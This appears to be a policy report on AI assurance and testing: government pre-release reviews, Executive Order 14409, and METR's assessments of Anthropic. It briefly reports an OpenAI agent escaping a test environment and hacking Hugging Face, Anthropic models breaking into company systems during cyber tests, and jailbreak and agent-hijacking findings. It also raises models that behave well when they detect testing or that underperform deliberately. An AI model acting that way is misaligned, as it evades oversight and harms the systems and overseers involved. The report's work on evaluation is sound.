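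AISI's free software has had a more direct effect on testing than its grants. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records the results. To test a chatbot on patient notes, a hospital would still have to write the tasks and the scoring rule, but not the software around them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models independently, has moved its evaluations to Inspect from software it had built itself. Inspect was publicly funded, but it began as software for AISI's own use, not as a grant proposal. AISI needed it every day and so had to keep it working, whereas many grant-funded tools lose their maintainers when the money runs out.

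### Programmes in the United States and Canada

The US has funded this kind of research for longer, mostly through defence and science agencies. The defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, when few companies had a commercial reason to explain their models' decisions. A later DARPA programme on robustness paid some teams to build defences against deceptive inputs and other teams to attack those defences. It also produced Armory, a free tool for testing them. In 2023 the National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy provided part of the money.

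The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a new DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, to be run with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan did not set a budget for the programme.

In 2024, Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its AI safety institute. Academics propose some of the research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the government directs the rest through its National Research Council. The institute, CIFAR and Australia's AI safety institute also support the Alignment Project. Pooling money this way lets a smaller country support good proposals from anywhere, but gives it less control over which subjects are researched.

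### Whether taxpayers are subsidising AI developers

These sums are tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, a rate at which the Alignment Project's entire £27 million would last about four hours. The companies' spending on safety research would be a fairer comparison, since data centres mostly serve customers, but companies rarely publish that figure. The gap also does not show that public funding is too small, since a team can build a useful medical benchmark for well under £1 million.

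Assurance also gets a small share of what governments spend on AI risk. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported about £600 million of British funding in October, with the largest part for biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic offered that biosecurity work up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about 19 times the value of NPL's contract. (Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has computing capacity to spare.)

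If developers can afford to fund safety research, taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for it. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* addresses this by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", and limits its grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities, research bodies and non-profits. The first condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to say its project depends on the grant.

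The case against public funding is strongest for alignment research, because a developer that learns how to train a more reliable model can sell a better product and so should pay for much of that work itself. The case is much weaker for tests that might embarrass the developer. Few developers will pay for such tests, and readers would have little reason to trust the results if they did, so independent testing needs money that the developer doesn't control.

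The Alignment Project only partly meets this condition. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. Their contributions reduce the cost to taxpayers, and pooled money is safer than a direct payment from a developer to its own auditor if the donors don't choose the projects. But a programme that expects to ask the same companies for money again may hesitate to fund work that criticises them. Governments could avoid this by charging large developers a compulsory levy and letting a public body decide how to spend it, much as financial firms pay for their regulator in the UK.

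Credits also make researchers dependent on the company that provides them, because the company can withdraw the credits and they can be used only to test its own models. A researcher comparing several companies' chatbots needs cash to buy access to any of them, and permission to publish the results.

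## Governments as testers of the most capable models

Researchers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased frontier model. Some governments have negotiated that permission and test the models with public money and their own staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models before release, and US security agencies have also had a role since June 2026.

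### Why governments do their own testing

Some model answers can be assessed only by people with classified knowledge. A reply to a question about nuclear weapon design may sound expert but be useless, and a private testing firm can't simply hire someone to check it against classified information. For this reason, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. It also helped the company build a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

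Developers may also show a government things that they would hesitate to show a private firm. To test safeguards thoroughly, testers want a version of the model with some of the safeguards switched off, and details of how the company monitors its users. Both would be valuable to a criminal. A government can offer secure buildings, vetted staff and legal penalties for leaks. OpenAI gave AISI both kinds of access in 2025. (Private evaluators sometimes get similar access, on terms the developer sets.)

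Neither institute charges the developer a fee, so neither can lose a client by reporting a bad result. But governments have interests of their own. The British department that runs AISI also wants AI companies to invest in the UK, and AISI's largest grant programme takes money from OpenAI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. (By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

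### From the agreement to the release decision

Governments arrange voluntary tests through agreements with developers. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They are public but not legally binding, and they cover investment and public services as well as safety. They don't specify how many days AISI gets with a new model.

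The developer then gives the testers access to a version of the model. In late 2024 OpenAI did this for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The American and British institutes jointly tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

For part of the hacking test, the American institute used 40 public challenges. In each, a model had to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system or breaking a code. The testers gave the same challenges to several other models for comparison.

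| | Challenges solved | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18 | 45% |
| Best comparison model | 14 | 35% |

o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, and three in cryptography that none of them had. This is fairly good evidence that o1 was the better hacker, but 40 challenges is a small test. The two models in the table differed on only four challenges, and o1 won all four. If they had been equally able and chance had decided each of those four, o1 would still have won them all one time in 16.

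The test also couldn't show whether o1 was dangerous, because nobody had agreed on what score would make a model a threat. The institutes had limited time, and some of the public challenges may have been in o1's training data.

Testers give their findings to the developer, which decides whether to release the model. Neither institute can forbid a release. OpenAI launched o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their report on 18 December, after customers had been using the model for nearly two weeks.

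Developers sometimes act on what testers find. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. The product was already on sale, which is a reason to keep testing after release.

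Governments can test openly downloadable models without an agreement with the developer. CAISI published a comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. When its testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An American agency has an obvious interest in finding Chinese models less secure, but outsiders can download the same DeepSeek model and check.

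Downloadable models also make it easier for many countries to run joint tests. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which institutes from several countries tested two such models in ten languages. The institutes used a shared set of translated prompts and compared an automated judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Joint exercises can reveal faults in a testing method that a single national team would miss, such as an automated judge that works well in English but badly in Telugu.

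### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

US officials became more worried about hacking in 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a new way of testing frontier models.

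Section 3 of the order, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes four parts:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process, which measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers.
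2. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
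4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days in step 3 end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe the step as a review in the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order doesn't set a minimum time between the partners' access and the public's.

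Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that stores a hospital's patient records. If the software company gets the model weeks before criminals do, it can fix the flaw first. Another section of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help, including access to covered models where appropriate.

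*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), annotates the order line by line. In it, CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri doubts that small hospitals and utilities could keep up, even with early access, because many have barely adopted the security practices of ten years ago. Learning about security flaws sooner does little for a hospital that can't install fixes promptly.

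Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger or if a developer disputes the designation. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, which some industry officials considered too long for their release schedules.

### What is known about the August framework

Officials finished the framework on time but did not make it public. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the tests were ready but did not immediately explain what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Shortly before, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a test environment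 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

As of 10 September 2026, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for its release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group supports rigorous tests of frontier models but objects that officials are deciding, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which products companies may release.

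The lawsuit has produced little. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to the commentator Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused to release the main documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

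The refusal came with an index of the 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

| Withheld record | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 |

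The government's reasons include national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists, from which it drew the trusted partners. The index doesn't identify any company or model. The 28 messages may concern many models or a few, so we can't tell from them how many models have gone through the process.

Officials were approving partners by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, for a temporary period, only government-approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four days later Anthropic announced a similar restriction for Mythos 5. Some of the early messages probably concern these two models, but the public record doesn't confirm it. As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have published the framework or a list of reviewed models.

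### Gaps in coverage

The Congressional Research Service identified three reasons a voluntary review might miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Even one refusal could remove much of the review's benefit. If five developers delay their models so that defenders can prepare, but a sixth releases an equally capable one immediately, attackers can use the sixth developer's model.

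Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the agencies try to find out. They could run a fixed set of hacking tasks in a few days, but they could keep searching for new ways around a model's safeguards indefinitely.

The narrow criteria are easier to confirm, because the order covers only cyber capabilities. James Sanders of CNAS noted that it leaves out other risks, such as help with biological weapons. It also applies only to models that a company plans to release, so a developer can use a more capable model internally for as long as it likes. Sanders warned that the order could encourage companies to keep more models internal. An internal model can still escape its test environment, as the incidents in July showed.

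Supporters of the order can reply that a narrow scheme was possible within two months, while a broader one would have needed new staff and probably a new law. The NSA also has most to offer in cyber security. These are good arguments for starting with hacking, but they weaken with each year the scheme isn't extended. Chilukuri thought the voluntary arrangement could work but questioned for how long, because it makes national security depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

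The review could also create a new risk, because agencies that collect details of the most capable models and the flaws those models can find become an attractive target for foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern and noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

### One agency that sets and applies the threshold

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear. Three agencies develop the benchmark together, and the director then makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. The framework may settle the point, but it has been withheld.

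Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 65%, but ten of the tasks are faulty and no model can complete them. A model that completes 60 of the other 90 scores 60% and is not designated, although it completed 67% of the working tasks. An agency that wrote the tasks and set the threshold might not notice the faults, because every model would fail the same ten tasks and the tasks would just seem hard.

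Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a bank or utility could tell whether it qualified.

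The research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors them. They could probably catch a faulty task, but they would be in a weaker position to object if officials moved the threshold to favour one company. The proposal would also use some of the 30 days, though Liu considered the added burden manageable.

Daniel Remler of CNAS asked why CAISI was not at least a joint leader, given its experience of testing frontier models. He also warned that allies might be less willing to adopt American technology if an intelligence agency vets it. The case for the NSA is that it knows more about real attacks than any civilian agency and can't share much of that knowledge with outsiders.

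### The directive to Anthropic and whether companies can refuse

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government turned to export controls. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

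The directive therefore had the effect of a complete shutdown, although it didn't order one. It didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said that it uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. These accounts come from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence.

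The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available to everyone again, but Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. They found no "universal jailbreak", meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The Amazon researchers' success is consistent with this result, because a narrower method can work on some requests and fail on others. It also shows that a model can pass a long pre-release test and still alarm the same government within days.

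The episode also matters to any company deciding whether to join the voluntary review, because the order's promise not to create a licence applies only to Section 3, and the government keeps its powers over exports and purchasing. Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed this out on 3 June, before the directive. By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to make its models available for all lawful purposes. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol before the framework existed, "at the request" of the administration, according to ABC News.

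This is reasonable evidence of pressure, but it doesn't prove that the review is compulsory. A company may agree to a request because it shares the concern, because it wants government contracts, or because an official review will reassure its customers. The clearest test would be a developer that refused the review, released a covered model and suffered no penalty. No such case is public, and while the list of reviewed models stays secret, outsiders might not recognise one. (The pledges in a separate White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary too, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.)

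### Secret tests and public standards

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. A task may depend on a real flaw in software that hospitals or power stations still use. Developers with access to the questions could also train a model to fail just enough of them to stay below the threshold.

But officials can keep test questions secret and still publish their method. Sanders noted that evaluators often withhold benchmark questions while publishing their methods and results, including for cyber risks, and he called the classified process unusual. Secrecy also gives officials more freedom to choose which models to cover. A fixed threshold will cover more models as the technology improves, while a rising one will cover only the leading models. If the threshold is secret, companies can't tell which kind the government has chosen.

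| | Classified benchmark | Published method with hidden questions | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the method | Cleared officials, and others if the government shares it | Anyone | Anyone who obtains the standard |
| Who can repeat the test | Cleared testers | Others can build a similar test | Any competent laboratory |
| Can a developer train on the questions? | Only if they leak | Only if they leak | Yes, if the standard contains them |

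A private assurance firm can learn almost nothing from the classified benchmark. It can't copy the tasks, compare its own scores with the NSA's or find out which of its methods miss real dangers. A standards committee can't use the results as evidence either. And a hospital that hears a model has passed a government review won't know what level of hacking ability the government accepted. (It would also be wrong to treat the review as evidence about summaries of patient notes, which the review doesn't examine.)

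Secrecy may also help the largest developers, because a company that has read the rules can plan its release dates and security work around them, while a smaller rival has to guess what they require. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

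NIST compromises in its face recognition tests by keeping many of the images secret but publishing its methods and results. The NSA could do the same by publishing how many tasks it uses, how many attempts each model gets and how it checks for faulty tasks, without revealing the tasks. It could also release old tasks once software companies have fixed the flaws those tasks depend on. Private firms could then test the same models on them and compare their scores with the government's.

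## What third-party assurance providers do and what access they need

Government testers examine only a few of the most capable models and have little reason to look at one hospital's chatbot. A hospital that wants an independent opinion has to find a private provider. How much that provider can conclude depends largely on what the developer lets it see.

### Who the providers are

Non-profit evaluators mostly study frontier models and publish what they find. The best known is METR, which said in an August 2026 update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Another, SecureBio, works on biological risks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators that Anthropic works with.

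Specialist start-ups sell tests, and often the software that runs them. PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI, which tested Changi Airport's chatbot, are two examples. The client normally receives the results and decides whether anyone else may see them.

Accounting, consulting and certification firms sell audits, advice and certificates. BSI, the UK's national standards body, offers checks of an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets. According to the UK government, BSI uses ISO/IEC TR 24027 to measure bias consistently. Clients often pay for such work so that they can show the results to their own customers.

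University groups mostly publish research. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs. Its error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only the public products and a well-chosen set of photographs.

A hospital would probably hire a start-up or an audit firm, but those firms publish little about how they carry out their engagements, much less than METR does.

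### One engagement, from scope to report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR (2026) reviewed one section of it. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Scope. METR looked only at the section on automated research. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.
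2. Criteria. METR asked whether Anthropic had presented enough evidence, whether its reasoning was sound, and what it could do to reduce the risk.
3. Access. Anthropic shared non-public material, and METR also used some that it had received for an earlier review.
4. Testing. METR compared Anthropic's argument with other evidence, including METR's own evaluations of the model.
5. Draft findings. METR found that a survey on how the model was used said little about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".
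6. Response. Anthropic planned changes to its public report, and METR wrote an updated review that anticipated them.
7. Report. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the original.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden this distinction between the conclusion and the evidence for it. METR also published both versions, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

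Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days of access to the model to make a preliminary assessment of its research abilities. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary of the assessment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell from that text what Anthropic changed, if anything.

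### What the tester needs to see

The UK roadmap lists five kinds of information that an assurance provider may need. For the hospital's chatbot, they would include:

- the limits of the system's intended use, such as which wards and types of notes it covers
- its inputs and outputs, including the training data and a sample of real summaries
- the algorithm and its parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training
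- oversight and change management, such as error reports and a record of every update
- documents on how the developer and the hospital govern the system

Few engagements need all five. Testers usually distinguish black-box access, which lets them only use the finished system, from white-box access, which lets them examine its inner workings. Grey-box access lies between the two.

| Access | Conclusion it can support | What the tester could still miss |
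|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The developer has sensible procedures on paper | Faults that nobody recorded |
| Black-box: queries to the finished system | How often it fails on cases like those tested | Why it fails, and faults that no test case triggers |
| Grey-box: also logs, hidden instructions or a version with some safeguards off | Which component failed, and how much safety depends on the safeguards | Faults that leave no trace in the logs |
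| White-box: also parameters, internal signals and perhaps training data | Whether test questions were in the training data, or whether a suspected internal mechanism affects the answers | Faults in parts of the model that nobody knows how to interpret |

Suppose the chatbot omits penicillin allergies in 3% of summaries. A black-box tester can measure that rate well. A grey-box tester with the search logs can also tell whether the search or the model caused the omissions. White-box access would add little here, because the hospital doesn't need to know which numbers in the model were responsible. Such access matters more for a frontier model that may behave well because it detects that it's being tested, since its answers alone may not reveal the reason.

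Two companies can each offer "grey-box" access and mean different things. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a paper for the defence think tank RUSI that drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers use one set of definitions for the three levels of access. A buyer should still ask for a list of exactly what the tester saw.

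### Why companies hold information back

Companies worry about trade secrets. A list of training data or a record of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work, and an assurance firm may work for that competitor next. The roadmap also mentions companies that put commercial delivery first or don't realise that their systems pose risks.

Security is a second reason. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Outside tests can also endanger other people. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic planned tighter controls on third-party test environments after incidents in cyber tests that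 involved the testing firm Irregular.

Many companies also don't know what to provide. They may hand over private data unnecessarily, or find that nobody kept the logs the tester needs. Missing logs are hard to reconstruct afterwards. If the hospital's supplier never recorded which version of the chatbot wrote each summary, an auditor can't work out whether an update caused a rise in errors.

Assurance providers would benefit from a standard list of material to request from developers. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a commentary on the UK roadmap, proposes one that includes a policy on versions, past incidents, run logs, test settings and the name of the person who can withdraw a faulty update. Much of that material reveals little about how the developer trained its model, so trade secrets are a weak reason for refusing to share it.

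### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Testers need access to staff and internal records to answer questions that concern the developer more than any single model. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that interviewed around 15 employees. The team examined benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the scores covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

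METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
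| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if progress rose from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit.

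Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published report shows that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models, but it omits the evidence that persuaded METR to stay near 2.

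The visible part of the estimate also depends on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Outsiders cannot rerun the internal models to confirm their scores.

METR did have the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know when important evidence is missing. In a less damaging case, Anthropic made five redactions in an earlier report on sabotage by AI, and METR (2026) found its stated reasons mostly accurate.

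The outside team also saw an estimate that the public could not. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

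An expert's private judgement is still a poor basis for a future standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can "verify" safety while companies make few structured claims to check and researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A second team could partly remedy the problem by reading the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publishing its own estimate. If the two teams' estimates were very different, readers would learn how much the result depended on who did the assessment.

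### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Sometimes a developer won't send its model's parameters to a tester, and the tester doesn't want the developer to see its questions and train the next model on them. They can put both the parameters and the questions in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them.

AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in a pilot described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The process had five steps:

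1. Each side put its secret material on its own server, with a harmless imitation that had the same format.
2. A researcher used the imitations to write the test, along with rules on what could enter the enclave and who would receive the results.
3. Both sides read the code and approved it. They could also confirm that the enclave was running the approved software, because a key built into the hardware signs a record of each layer of software and an outside service checks the signatures.
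4. The servers sent the real model and the real questions to the enclave through encrypted channels, and the enclave ran the test.
5. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down and deleted what remained.

The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but the transfers and computing took only 71 seconds. People spent most of the rest working out and approving the test. At that rate, 50 separate tests would need more than 22 hours of joint calls, so a busy tester would want approval for a whole set of tests at once.

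The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The researcher could also see the model's design, which a developer would usually want to hide. A frontier model needs many processors, and the timing of messages between them could leak information.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes later tests of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested it with unreleased questions. The testers couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluation, partly to inform voluntary standards.

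An enclave can't protect information that the approved code reveals. If the code returned the model's full answers to the developer, the developer could guess many of the questions. The hospital would also need to know that the model in the enclave was the one it had bought. The supplier could publish a digital fingerprint of the model for the tester to compare, but someone would have to check the hospital's version against it too. An enclave also can't help with interviews or with records that the company never kept.

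### What governments can do about access

Model contract terms are probably the cheapest way for a hospital to secure the access an AI tester needs. A hospital has some bargaining power before it buys, but few hospitals have lawyers who know what to ask for on a tester's behalf. A health ministry could draft a clause that lets a tester of the hospital's choice see the logs, gives the tester a fixed number of days with each major update and allows the hospital to share the results with other hospitals. The clause should also specify how the tester must protect what it sees. EU model clauses for public buyers of AI already include a right to audit. Standard terms help small buyers most, because a request is harder for a supplier to refuse when every hospital makes it.

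In its 2025 roadmap, the British government asked a planned consortium to map what different assurance services need access to, as a basis for best-practice guidelines. It also said it would explore ways to put those guidelines into effect. The roadmap cites IEEE 7001, a transparency standard, and describes it as a requirement for all government-funded AI systems. That description is too strong, because a standard is binding only when a law or contract requires it.

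Testers who work without the developer's permission may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because terms of service often forbid the kind of attack a red-teamer needs to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) called on developers to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Governments could put such a promise into law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing whether a chatbot recommends less care for women. A legal protection would need conditions, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first, or criminals could claim it too.

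None of these measures would make a frontier developer open its internal records, and under a voluntary system the developer chooses who examines it. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. METR did get access to the model.

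### Who sets the scope and who may publish

An honest tester can still give a misleading picture if the developer chooses the questions. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and it told readers about the change. If contracts required testers to publish the original scope and every later change, readers wouldn't have to rely on testers to volunteer that information.

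In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. According to a Ukrainian report on the arrangement (Sizov, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR is allowed to say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms look better for readers than letting Anthropic redact anything non-public, as it still could in the assessment METR published three weeks later.

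Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small for the job, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed such ties. It also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk but doesn't remove it. But the field has so few experts that a rule as strict as the one for financial auditors might leave almost nobody to do the work.

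### Payment by the developer, a pool or the state

Most commercial testers are paid by the company they examine, and the history of bond ratings suggests that this can affect an assessor's judgment. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings until 1974, when it also began to charge issuers. Its ratings then rose and the difference disappeared. This doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong, but it is a bad sign that they changed when the source of payment did.

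When a pooled fund pays auditors, they don't depend on the company they audit for their fees. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator. For a random group of factories, a central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

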